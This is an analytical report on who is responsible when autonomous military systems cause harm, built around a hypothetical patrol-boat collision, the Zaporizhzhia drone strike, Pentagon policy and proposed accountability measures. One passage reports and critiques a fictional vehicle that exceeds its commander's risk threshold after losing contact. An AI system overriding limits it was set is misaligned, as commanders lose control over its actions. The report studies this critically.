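Squadron A's technician could face military discipline if he was reckless or negligent, but he almost certainly did not commit a war crime, because nobody attacked the fishing vessel. War crimes are serious violations of international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and others in armed conflict. The injured fishermen may still have a claim against the state that sent the boat, or against company D. Each of these legal routes has a different test.

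| Route | Who answers | What someone has to prove | The patrol boat's collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The country | A breach of an international obligation by people acting for the state | Possible, if the boat broke the rules on avoiding collisions |
| Individual criminal responsibility | Anyone who commits, orders or assists a war crime | A serious violation, normally with intent or knowledge | Very unlikely |
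| Command responsibility | A superior | Crimes by subordinates that the superior failed to prevent or punish | Very unlikely, because no subordinate committed a war crime |
| Military discipline | A service member | A breach of duty or orders, sometimes through neglect alone | The likeliest route |
| Supplier liability | A company | Usually a defect, negligence or a broken contract | Possible but difficult |

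### States, suppliers and service members

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study, describes state responsibility as the baseline for violations of humanitarian law. A claimant has to show that an act or omission broke an international obligation and that whoever was behind it acted for the state. The general rules don't require personal fault or damage, although a particular obligation may. State responsibility therefore works well when several units share the work. A, B and C belong to one country's armed forces, so the fishermen's government could bring a claim without first working out who should have read the analyst's email.

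A state can also pay without accepting blame. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Some families had also sued the American government and companies that built the Aegis system. A US appeals court ruled against the families in 1992 because American law bars claims arising from combat in wartime.

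Suppliers have some protection in peacetime too. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. The US Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. Company D's note about high waves would help it meet the last condition. It might have more trouble showing that the Navy had approved the new radar filter in any detail. The fishermen could also sue in their own country's courts, which might apply different rules.

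Military discipline covers much more ordinary failures. Neglect alone can make an American service member guilty of dereliction of duty, the offence that the captain of the USS John S. McCain admitted. But a service does not have to punish anyone, even after a deadly mistake. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that the attack was unintentional and so not a war crime. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

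### What makes a commander criminally responsible

A commander who orders a war crime is guilty of that crime directly. Command responsibility covers a superior who failed to deal with crimes that subordinates committed. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors have to prove the subordinates' crimes and then three things about the commander:

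1. The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crimes, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish what they did.
2. The commander knew that they were committing crimes or about to, or should have known in the circumstances.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation.

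The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. The United States has not joined the court, but its law of war manual recognizes command responsibility.

The knowledge requirement matters when warnings don't reach the unit they are meant for. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a narrower test than the Rome Statute does. A commander had to have some information that would have put him on notice, but he had no general duty to seek more. Under that test, B's commander would be harder to convict if every warning went to squadron A's closed office. Under the Rome Statute's test, judges could ask why he had no arrangement for receiving warnings. That seems the better question because it gives commanders no reason to avoid warnings.

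These tests are far more demanding than the US Navy's rule that a captain's responsibility is absolute. The Navy can end a captain's career over something he could not have known. Neither that rule nor Britain's system of duty holders by itself makes anyone a war criminal.

### Which commander controls a borrowed crew

Suppose the patrol boat carries a machine gun, and the operator deliberately fires on fishermen. B's commander has operational control, so he can order her to stop. Squadron A's commander kept the power to discipline her when he lent her to B, so he can punish her afterwards. Both may have effective control, since the test depends on what a commander could actually do. International judges have accepted that several superiors can be responsible for the same subordinate. B's commander can't punish her himself, but that doesn't excuse doing nothing, because he can report her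 to someone who can.

Centre C's analysts may have some influence over the operator, but that does not amount to effective control. Even if C has a switch that stops the boat, it controls the boat but not the sailor at the console. C's commander is the superior of C's own analysts, and company D's managers may be the superiors of its programmers.

The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba shows how hard it can be to judge a commander whose forces are working for someone else. Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, sent troops to the Central African Republic in 2002 to help its president. They murdered, raped and looted. ICC trial judges found that he had kept effective control from across the border and convicted him in 2016. Two years later, appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a distant commander could do to investigate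 crimes in another country. Squadron A's commander could make the same argument about a detachment 2,000 kilometres away.

A change of command can also leave a gap in responsibility. In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held, again by three votes to two, that a commander is not criminally responsible for crimes his subordinates committed before he took over. If the operator fires at 02:50 and B hands the detachment to another task group at 03:00, the new commander may not be criminally liable for failing to punish her, and B's commander has lost some of his power to do so.

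The US military may soon have a much larger version of this arrangement. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for one four-star headquarters to bring together the services' drone efforts, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and creating it requires legislation. If it trains crews and buys the systems while regional commands use them, it could be in squadron A's position for the whole military.

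### Why a machine is a poor subordinate

Command responsibility does not fit autonomous software well, even if the software is treated as the commander's subordinate. The doctrine requires somebody else to have committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Software that mistakes a fishing boat for a fast attack craft has neither, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent.

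Punishing a classifier does not make sense either. A commander can retrain it or remove it from a boat, but that is maintenance. Commanders have a duty to punish partly because punishment shows other soldiers what will happen if they do the same thing.

The analogy also makes the commander seem further from the act than he is. If he launches a weapon that chooses its own targets, he has used force himself, so his decision to launch it is the obvious place to start when assigning responsibility. Command responsibility still applies between the people involved. If a lieutenant knowingly sends such a weapon to attack civilians and his superior does nothing, both may be guilty.

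### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed craft, so an unarmed patrol boat falls outside it. The duties depend on a person's or organization's role:

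- People who authorize, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.
- Combatant commanders, who lead the military's regional and other joint commands, must use each weapon in a way that is consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. They must not move it to a use that needs senior review without getting that approval.
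- The military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, which develop the weapons, must design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." They must also test the weapons, certify that operators have been trained, arrange legal reviews and provide for monitoring.

Company D is not on this list. Its engineers have to meet the directive's standards only if its contract requires them to.

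Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent. A measure in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, calls for the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted.

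The directive comes closer to naming a monitor than the Department's guide for unmanned systems does. The "owning Component", such as the Navy, must provide for monitoring that shows when changes to a weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, the reviewing officials must also verify that someone will look for changes in its surroundings, data and use. If the patrol boat were armed and autonomous, someone in the Navy should therefore have noticed that it had new radar software and was working in a busier strait. But the directive does not identify who in the Navy has this job. Like the program office's hazard tracking, this monitoring is not meant to cover conditions on a particular night, such as the waves.

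America's allies describe the human role differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". A British unit that borrows an American weapon might have to meet all three standards, but none of them specifies whether British or American officers must act.

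### What changed in 2026

The directive may have changed since 2023. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. As of early December, it was not publicly clear whether the Pentagon had issued the update.

The memorandum makes commanders "responsible and accountable" at every level, but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It does not assign responsibility for a mistaken strike. A clause more relevant to company D requires agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system that troops depend on unless the federal government knows and approves. That would rule out secret updates, but squadron A's maintenance office is part of the federal government, so its knowledge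 might be enough even if B's commander knew nothing.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the military adopts such systems, it may be that no human decides to attack a particular target, and investigators would have to rely more on earlier decisions about where and how to use the system.

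MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes another new rule, an instruction in effect since 8 September that keeps software developers fully accountable for code they generate with AI. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. This makes it easier to establish who approved a faulty radar filter, but it does not give the fishermen a right to sue that person.

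Pentagon AI projects have not always followed the rules on monitoring. For a review published in October, the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of these projects, which included weapons and surveillance tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which makes this finding somewhat less serious than it sounds. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for this guidance had filled three of its ten posts as of February. It also quotes Representative Don Bacon, who told a 2025 hearing that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in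 who is responsible for what."

### Whether autonomy leaves a gap

Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly take the blame. The legal version of this argument is the accountability gap, in which civilians are killed unlawfully and nobody can be held legally responsible. Bo and colleagues do not think this gap is inevitable, but they identify four reasons why it could be hard to trace a violation to a state or a person.

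First, states disagree about what humanitarian law requires people to do when software selects the targets, so it is hard to prove that someone broke that law.

The second difficulty is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Suppose a commander knows that his drones' software mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for military ones, and that the drones will come across 100 civilian lorries in a month. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the drones will attack at least one civilian lorry that month is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), though the chance for any particular lorry is only 2%. A court that examines one attack at a time might decide that the commander did not know it would happen.

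The third difficulty is that engineers, buyers, planners and commanders may each set part of a weapon's behaviour (the "problem of many hands"), and states have not agreed on how to divide their legal duties. Finally, investigators may be unable to determine why the software acted as it did, although digital logs could make their work easier.

The usual reply is that existing law already applies to the people who decide a weapon is ready, choose what it will look for, and launch it in a particular place. On this view, the weapon's unpredictability is a poor excuse and even evidence against the person who used it, because launching a weapon whose effects nobody can limit may itself be an unlawful indiscriminate attack.

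This reply works well for state responsibility, which doesn't depend on finding one guilty person, and for anyone who uses an autonomous weapon to attack civilians on purpose. It is much weaker for people who are careless. Bo and colleagues point out that the war crime of indiscriminate attack has no international definition, and that failing to take precautions is not itself an international crime. So a state can break the law through the carelessness of ten people, none of whom has committed a war crime. In many of these cases, domestic disciplinary action will be the only personal consequence.

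However, this gap exists even without autonomy. People chose the targets at Kunduz and Kabul, and no one faced a criminal trial. Autonomy could widen the gap by spreading decisions among more people and moving those decisions earlier, when each person knows less about who will be in danger.

The SIPRI study does not cover corporate responsibility, so it leaves open how much suppliers could fill the gap. A company might also take the blame that belongs to a commander, which would be the reverse of the moral crumple zone.

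### The Zaporizhzhia strike

A strike in Ukraine has made these questions less hypothetical. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarizes a New York Times investigation published in August 2026. On 6 July, about six small drones flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia with no radio link to an operator. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The software on one drone selected the target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognize. It flew wide of that target and hit an apartment building instead, and the blast caught people who had taken shelter there. Three of them died of their injuries: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

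Two of the drones' onboard computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington think tank, called the incident the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the case, but the recovered code is stronger evidence than their opinions.

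If Russian forces launched the drone, their conduct counts as Russia's own. A claimant would then have to show that the attack broke the law, which depends largely on whom the petrol station served. Attacking a station that served only civilians would be illegal, whether a pilot or software picked out the target. If the station supplied the army, attacking it might be lawful, but the attackers still had to take feasible precautions and avoid civilian harm that was excessive compared with the military advantage they expected.

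The case for a gap is fairly strong here. The operators did not designate a specific target, and they could not call the drone back once it was in the city. The programmer who taught it to recognize propane tanks may not have known where it would fly. Each could blame the other, and no one can tell from the computers what either was thinking.

But several people made decisions that a court could examine. Someone loaded images of the route, someone chose propane tanks as a type of target, and someone launched the drones towards a place where civilians lived, although nobody could redirect them in flight. The drones had no radio link so that they could not be jammed in the usual way. A court would have to decide whether that military advantage justified giving up the ability to call off the attack.

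The three people apparently died because the drone missed the target its software had chosen, not because the software chose them or the apartment building beside them. A drone with a pilot can miss too. A pilot might have seen the people and steered away, or might have lost the link to jamming a few seconds earlier. The strike is therefore good evidence that drones now select targets near civilians without supervision, but weaker evidence that target selection caused the deaths.

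Prosecutors could use command responsibility against a superior only if they proved that the launch crew had committed a crime. The ICC can consider crimes in Ukraine, although Russia does not recognize its authority. In 2024, it issued arrest warrants for three senior Russian officers and a former defence minister over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system, partly on the basis of command responsibility. Prosecutors can therefore use the doctrine for long-range attacks, but a warrant does not ensure that the accused will be arrested.

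The onboard computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which starts at $249 and is sold to students and start-ups. Nvidia says it does not sell the product in Russia, though it is available from resellers. It would be hard to hold Nvidia liable on these facts, because it sells a general-purpose computer and had little connection to the decision to attack. Whoever wrote the code for recognizing propane tanks was much more directly connected to that decision.

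### What the Geneva talks decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019, their expert group agreed, among other guiding principles, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. It also agreed that states must ensure accountability by operating weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control". Bo and colleagues found it still unclear what such a chain would look like for autonomous weapons.

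In early September 2026, the experts agreed on a text about what these weapons are and what limits should apply to them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes it as a set of elements for a possible agreement, with no decision on whether it would be binding. The text was still unpublished in October, so the public can't tell whether it divides responsibility among commanders, operators and developers.

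The treaty's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, needed everyone's agreement to make a decision. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding.

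News accounts of the conference report no decision on responsibility along the chain of command, though the experts could take up the subject before their mandate ends. Existing humanitarian law still applies. The 2019 principle is the closest the talks are known to have come to a rule on such responsibility, but it does not settle which of two commanders is responsible when one lends the other a weapon.

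## What would close the gaps, and at what cost?

An armed force can settle which of two commanders is responsible for a borrowed boat in the order that lends it, without a treaty. Researchers have also proposed more ambitious remedies, including maps that limit a drone's autonomy and a new safety approval for software. Most of these are still only proposals, and some would not have solved the problem of the analyst's unread email.

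### Approving the software's judgement

Britain's separate approvals for a machine and its crew leave out the decisions that software makes. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap with a handgun. Certificates cover the gun and training covers the soldier who pulls the trigger, but neither would cover software in the gun that decided when to fire.

Spayne and colleagues give a grimmer example, in which a warship's software detects a fire in a machinery space with engineers inside. The software estimates that they can neither put out the fire nor escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and releases a gas that removes the oxygen, which kills the engineers and saves the ship. An inspector could show that every detector and valve worked, and a training office could show that the engineers were competent, but nobody would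 have examined whether the software should make that choice.

Their third approval, "safe to operate itself safely", would cover the choice and leave the other two in place. Before buying a system, the organization would set its requirements and map everything the system will interact with. It would then assess the risks, including whether an operator could take over when the system changes mode, and decide whether the job needs autonomy at all. Specialists would check the training data as well as the hardware. The system would get only interim approval for a particular environment. Full approval would follow long use with well-documented results, and the authorities could withdraw it at any time.

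For the invented patrol boat, interim approval might cover version 3.1 of the software in waves of up to 2.5 metres. Company D's new radar filter would then need fresh evidence before the boat went back to sea.

But the software may change faster than anyone can collect that evidence. Suppose the Navy wants to be 95% confident that the boat's software causes fewer than one collision per 10,000 hours. Even with no collisions, it would need about 30,000 hours of operation (10,000 × ln 20). At 20 hours a day, one boat would take just over four years. Ten boats could do it in five months, but only if company D did not change the software during that time.

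Spayne and colleagues already accept that nobody can fully assure software that may respond unpredictably to new situations, so they propose to build trust gradually and keep monitoring the system in service. Engineers could also reuse most of their evidence after an update that only changed the colours on the console. They could reuse less of it after adding a new radar filter, because that affects what the boat can detect.

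Other researchers also doubt that engineers can yet do this well. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, find that safety arguments for AI-based systems still have gaps compared with those for conventional safety-critical systems, and think the extra methods they identify may partly reduce these gaps. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, criticize safety assurance for often focusing on technical measures such as overall performance and neglecting the organizations around the system. For example, measuring a radar's detection rate would not reveal a problem like Squadron A's closed office.

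The third approval would also be expensive. Spayne and colleagues warn that autonomous systems often cost far more than the people they replace, and that the checking could become a "cottage industry" where it isn't needed. For now, they consider it unviable to make autonomy the rule rather than the exception when buying systems. Asking whether the organization needs autonomy is therefore perhaps the most useful step in the scheme, because a navy that settles for a simple autopilot and a sailor with a camera avoids most of the expense.

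### What 20 interviews can support

The 20 people Spayne and colleagues interviewed agreed that humans should be able to turn a system's autonomy up and down. Some described developers who had left out manual controls and later had to add them or abandon their trials.

The interviews are useful evidence that practitioners run into the problem, but they can't show how common it is because the interviewees were not a random sample. Even in a random sample of 20, unanimous agreement would be consistent with about 14% of the wider group disagreeing. The interviews also can't show that a third approval prevents accidents. Testing that would require comparing real systems that use a third approval with similar systems that don't.

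The interviews were also a weak test of the framework because, according to Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely*, the researchers used them to refine it. The same project page reports that conference audiences then debated the framework fiercely, and it describes workshops to test it before final publication. The project was due to end in June 2026, but no workshop results appear to be public, and Cranfield University's *Peter Spayne* lists two journal articles, neither of which is a validation study. Spayne has founded a consultancy that advises organizations on adopting AI and autonomy, according to Defence IQ's *Peter Spayne*. This commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else test the framework, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

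### Orders written before the mission

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes holding commanders responsible for decisions they make before launch. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would sign a similar "advance control directive" for a machine that will be out of contact, or that will act too fast or too slowly for people to follow.

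The commander would first work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow the simulation down for a cyber defence system that reacts in milliseconds and speed it up for an undersea survey that lasts for weeks, so that people could follow both. The directive would then list the authorized missions, the conditions, the acceptable risks and the safety procedures. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. When contact returned, the machine would deliver a record of its actions.

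Devitt thinks the officer who signs needs an intimate knowledge of the system, while more senior commanders need a good summary and should accept ultimate responsibility. When a boat is lent, squadron A knows the system and B's commander knows the mission. B's commander should probably sign, because he can cancel the patrol, but only after A's commander has confirmed the technical part in writing. Since Devitt blames only people who understood the situation, B's commander's signature would do very little to make him responsible if A left out company D's note about high waves.

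Her nine suggested headings include the system's sensors and vulnerabilities but not its software version, so B's staff would have to add a line making the directive valid only for version 3.1. Without that line, the updated boat could have gone to sea under the directive even if everybody had read it carefully.

The medical comparison also supports the sceptics' best argument. Devitt herself reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness changes in ways patients did not imagine when they signed. Combat is hardly more predictable. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that commanders can confine it to functions simple enough to plan for. This answer is much weaker for a boat chasing a smuggler through a fishing fleet than for one crossing open water. The directive also has to cover inaction.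 Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help people on a stranded boat if helping would reveal its position, which someone would have to decide before it sailed.

### Orders that state a purpose

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They would extend mission command to machines. Under mission command, which many Western armies practise, a commander explains what he wants and why, then lets subordinates decide how to do it. Their machine works out its own actions within the commander's intent, whereas Devitt's follows a list of authorized actions.

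They illustrate it with a fictional ground vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which is within its authority because it adds only 2% or 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends its message, detects that it has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour when the vehicle is partway along it and approves, although he notes that the vehicle has exceeded its risk threshold.

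Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and it was one for the soldier. But the commander's limit stopped constraining the vehicle just when he could no longer enforce it. The vehicle could not have determined whether he had just learned of an ambush on the detour. The soldier's survival also makes the gamble easier to approve.

Waiting beside the tree might have killed the soldier, and most human drivers would probably have gone round. A longer order, such as "if you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10%", would still have been the better fix, because the commander would then have made the decision himself.

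The same freedom would be more worrying on the patrol boat. If the software interpreted its purpose as guarding the strait, relaxing the wave limit could serve that purpose whenever a smuggler appeared. B's commander could let the software trade time against fuel but forbid it to relax any limit that protects other people. He would also need to stay in contact with the boat. Hepworth and colleagues list good communication between commander and robot among the main requirements for their approach, even though they recommend it partly because links fail.

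### A map with a ceiling on autonomy

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, proposes that a machine's location and the time should determine how much it may do without human approval. The Lieber Institute, the US Military Academy's centre for the law of war, published the piece, but the views are Carey's own. He argues that requiring a person to approve every attack has become unworkable in Ukraine, where jamming cuts operators' links to their machines and there are more targets than they can properly review.

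Under his scheme, each system would carry certified ratings that show how far people can trust it with particular tasks. Commanders would divide the operating area into cells, classify each cell's risk, and set a ceiling on autonomy there for a limited time. In an empty cell, a suitably rated drone might choose its own targets for two hours. In a cell with a hospital, it would need a higher rating or direct human control. The drone would carry the map from launch, so it could change its behaviour as it crossed a cell boundary without waiting for a message. When the time ran out, it would drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new designation.

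Carey wrote about weapons, but the idea could also work for navigation. B's staff could let the patrol boat steer itself in the open northern half of the strait from 01:00 to 05:00 and require the operator to steer on the ferry route. After an accident, investigators could find out who drew the cell, when, and with what information.

The boat would have to track its position accurately. When satellite navigation fails, it can use its own motion sensors, but the error grows over time. If the error grows by half a mile an hour and the cell leaves a one-mile margin beside the ferry route, the boat can rely on the map for only two hours. Carey would make this drift part of the certification and bar a system from operating autonomously in a cell that needs greater precision than it can maintain.

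Keeping the map accurate would be harder. Suppose fishing boats enter a cell at random, about once every 12 hours. If B's staff check that the cell is empty and open it for one hour, the chance that a boat arrives in that time is 8%. With a six-hour window, it is 39%. Shorter windows are safer but need more staff. Reviewing thirty cells at ten minutes each takes five hours of work, so hourly reviews would keep five people busy at all times, while reviews every six hours would need less than one full-time person.

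Carey accepts that most of the work is in classifying the cells correctly and reclassifying them as the battle moves. He notes that military staffs already do similar work when they declare no-fire areas or open an area to attack for a set period. He would welcome AI that drafts the map as long as people decide on the final version. But an officer who approves thirty machine-drawn cells at three in the morning could be in much the same position as an operator who approves every target.

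### Who makes the changes when the link is down

Suppose B's staff learn at 02:00 that a fishing fleet has entered the northern half of the strait. The unmanned boat is out of contact and is authorized to steer itself there until 05:00.

Under Devitt's scheme, nobody can change the directive until contact returns, and the staff use what they learn to write the next one. Under the Lieber Institute scheme, nobody can change the map either, but the permission expires at 05:00. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, the machine adapts on its own and a person reviews its decision afterwards. In this case, the boat could adapt only if its radar detected the fleet, and the faulty radar filter makes that doubtful.

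The length of each permission therefore matters a great deal. By choosing 05:00, B's commander has accepted that the boat may act on false information for three hours. One-hour windows would limit this to one hour at most. Devitt's directive should probably include an expiry time too.

Expiry can also create danger. If the most restrictive mode requires a human operator and the link is still down, nobody is steering the boat. An enemy who knows the expiry time could jam the link until 05:00 and take the boat out of the patrol. B's commander therefore has to decide beforehand what the boat will do in that case, such as move at 3 knots to a waiting area away from the ferries. That instruction belongs in a directive, so the two schemes work better together than alone.

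Researchers have also proposed technical checks that would make a system confirm it still has the authority to act before it does so.

### Separate duties for everyone in the chain

Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy full of refugees because his sensor drones have misread the data and classified the vehicles as military. They argue that liability should depend on how the person and the machine interacted.

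A chain-of-responsibility model gives developers, buyers, trainers, commanders and operators separate duties and makes each answer for their own, so investigators do not have to find a single culprit. In the convoy case, they could ask whether the developer had tested the drones on civilian traffic, whether the buyer had required those tests, whether anyone had taught the pilot when to doubt the drones, and whether his commander knew that refugees were on the road.

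Most of Australia already regulates heavy trucks this way. Companies that schedule deliveries, load trucks or send goods have safety duties, as do the driver and the driver's employer. A scheduler who sets a delivery time that the driver can meet only by speeding may break the law even if nobody crashes. The parties cannot sign their duties away, and each must do what is reasonably practicable even if somebody else has the same duty.

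For the patrol boat, company D would have to test the radar filter in high waves or clearly restrict its use. The program office would have to give B the hazard records, and squadron A would have to train the detachment to recognize late contacts. B's commander would have to ask about open faults before each patrol, and the operator would have to report what she saw. The people at centre C, who neither operate nor command the boat, are not among the five parties usually listed and would need a duty of their own.

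Separate duties might reproduce the original problem, in which everybody did their part and the boat still hit a fishing vessel. The Australian rule partly addresses this. If C had a duty to do whatever was reasonably practicable to get a warning to someone who could stop the boat, emailing a closed office would not be enough when the analyst had a telephone. But such a vague duty also encourages people to protect themselves with records and lawyers, and company D might send fewer updates or charge more for them. The armed forces would also have to enforce the duty in different ways, because they can discipline an analyst but can only sue a company or withhold its payment.

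### Four simpler measures

The fleet could start by making one person responsible for the safe operating envelope. This person would keep the current limits on a single page, approve every change to them and receive every warning about them. The job suits the watch officer aboard B's flagship, because someone always holds that post and can reach the operator within seconds. He may know little about radar filters, so squadron A would have to give him an engineer to call. He would also need the power to refuse an update, or he could be blamed for changes he couldn't stop.

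The fleet could also put stop authority in writing whenever the boat changes hands. The order would state who may stop the boat, what "stop" means in a shipping lane, and who may start it again. B's commander may fear that a nervous analyst will keep interrupting his patrols, but he can estimate the time he would lose. If C wrongly stopped the boat for 20 minutes three times a month, that would take one hour out of 600. In a fight, the same 20 minutes could matter enormously, as the battalion at Sangin believed when it discouraged analysts from interrupting strikes. The order could therefore let B's commander suspend C's authority for a stated period, with his name recorded beside the decision.

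Shared logs would let A, B, C and D see the same faults, software versions, alarms and handovers. They are cheap, but people have to read them. The station's log at Nogales listed 16 console lockups before the Predator B crashed. To be useful, a log would need to require someone to acknowledge a serious entry within, say, 15 minutes, and alert the flagship if nobody did. It would also need to hide the boat's position from most of company D's staff. Sailors would soon record less in the log if the fleet used it to punish them.

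The last measure would automatically send a risk decision back to a higher echelon when the limits or assumptions behind it change. A new software version, a new mission or nine times the expected running hours would suspend the earlier acceptance of the risk. The US standard already requires someone with the right authority to accept a revised risk, but somebody first has to notice the change. Under a similar arrangement, operators of American nuclear plants can make many changes themselves but need the regulator's approval to alter the plant's formal operating limits. They can depart from those limits in an emergency to protect the public.

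Commanders would have good reason to dislike this. If 20 units each reported two changes a week, and each change took three hours to judge, the higher office would need three full-time officers. Units would wait for answers, and some would stop reporting small changes. The fleet could reduce the delay by letting a unit keep using the last accepted arrangement while it waits. Under that rule, Squadron A would have kept version 3.1, and the patrol would have gone ahead on time.

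### The measures compared

| Measure | Gap it closes on the patrol boat | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to operate itself safely | No approval covers the software's own decisions | Speed, since important updates need new evidence, and specialist staff |
| Advance control directive | Nobody has decided what the boat may do when out of contact | Staff time before each new kind of mission |
| Commander's intent for machines | The boat meets a problem that its orders did not foresee | Little speed, but the commander gives up some control over limits |
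| Autonomy ceilings by area | One permission covers both open water and the ferry route | Staff to update the map, and patrol time when permissions expire |
| Chain of responsibility | Each party stops at the edge of its own job | Speed and staff, through slower updates, more records and legal work |
| Named owner of the envelope | Nobody sees all the limits together | Part of a watch officer's time, and some of A's freedom to change software |
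| Written stop authority | C sees a danger but cannot act on it | About an hour of patrol a month in the example, and some of B's freedom |
| Shared log | The release note and C's warning stay in separate offices | Staff time to read entries, and security work |
| Automatic return of risk decisions | An old acceptance survives a new update or heavier use | Local initiative, and three officers in the example |

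The cheap measures could have prevented this collision at several points. Squadron A would have needed a new decision to install the update, the watch officer would have seen the release note, and the analyst could have stopped the boat herself. But these measures would have done little if version 3.1 had also been bad at detecting wooden boats, because every record would have been in order. The third approval might have revealed that flaw if the testers had thought to use wooden boats.

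Some of the measures also work against each other. A commander who wants software to act on its own will dislike having to send every changed assumption to a higher headquarters. The chain-of-responsibility model gives many people a duty to act, but naming one owner can give those same people an excuse to leave the task to that owner.

The fleet can at least test the simple measures before it depends on them. Centre C could send a practice warning at two in the morning on a Saturday, without telling anyone else which night, and record how many minutes pass before the boat slows down.
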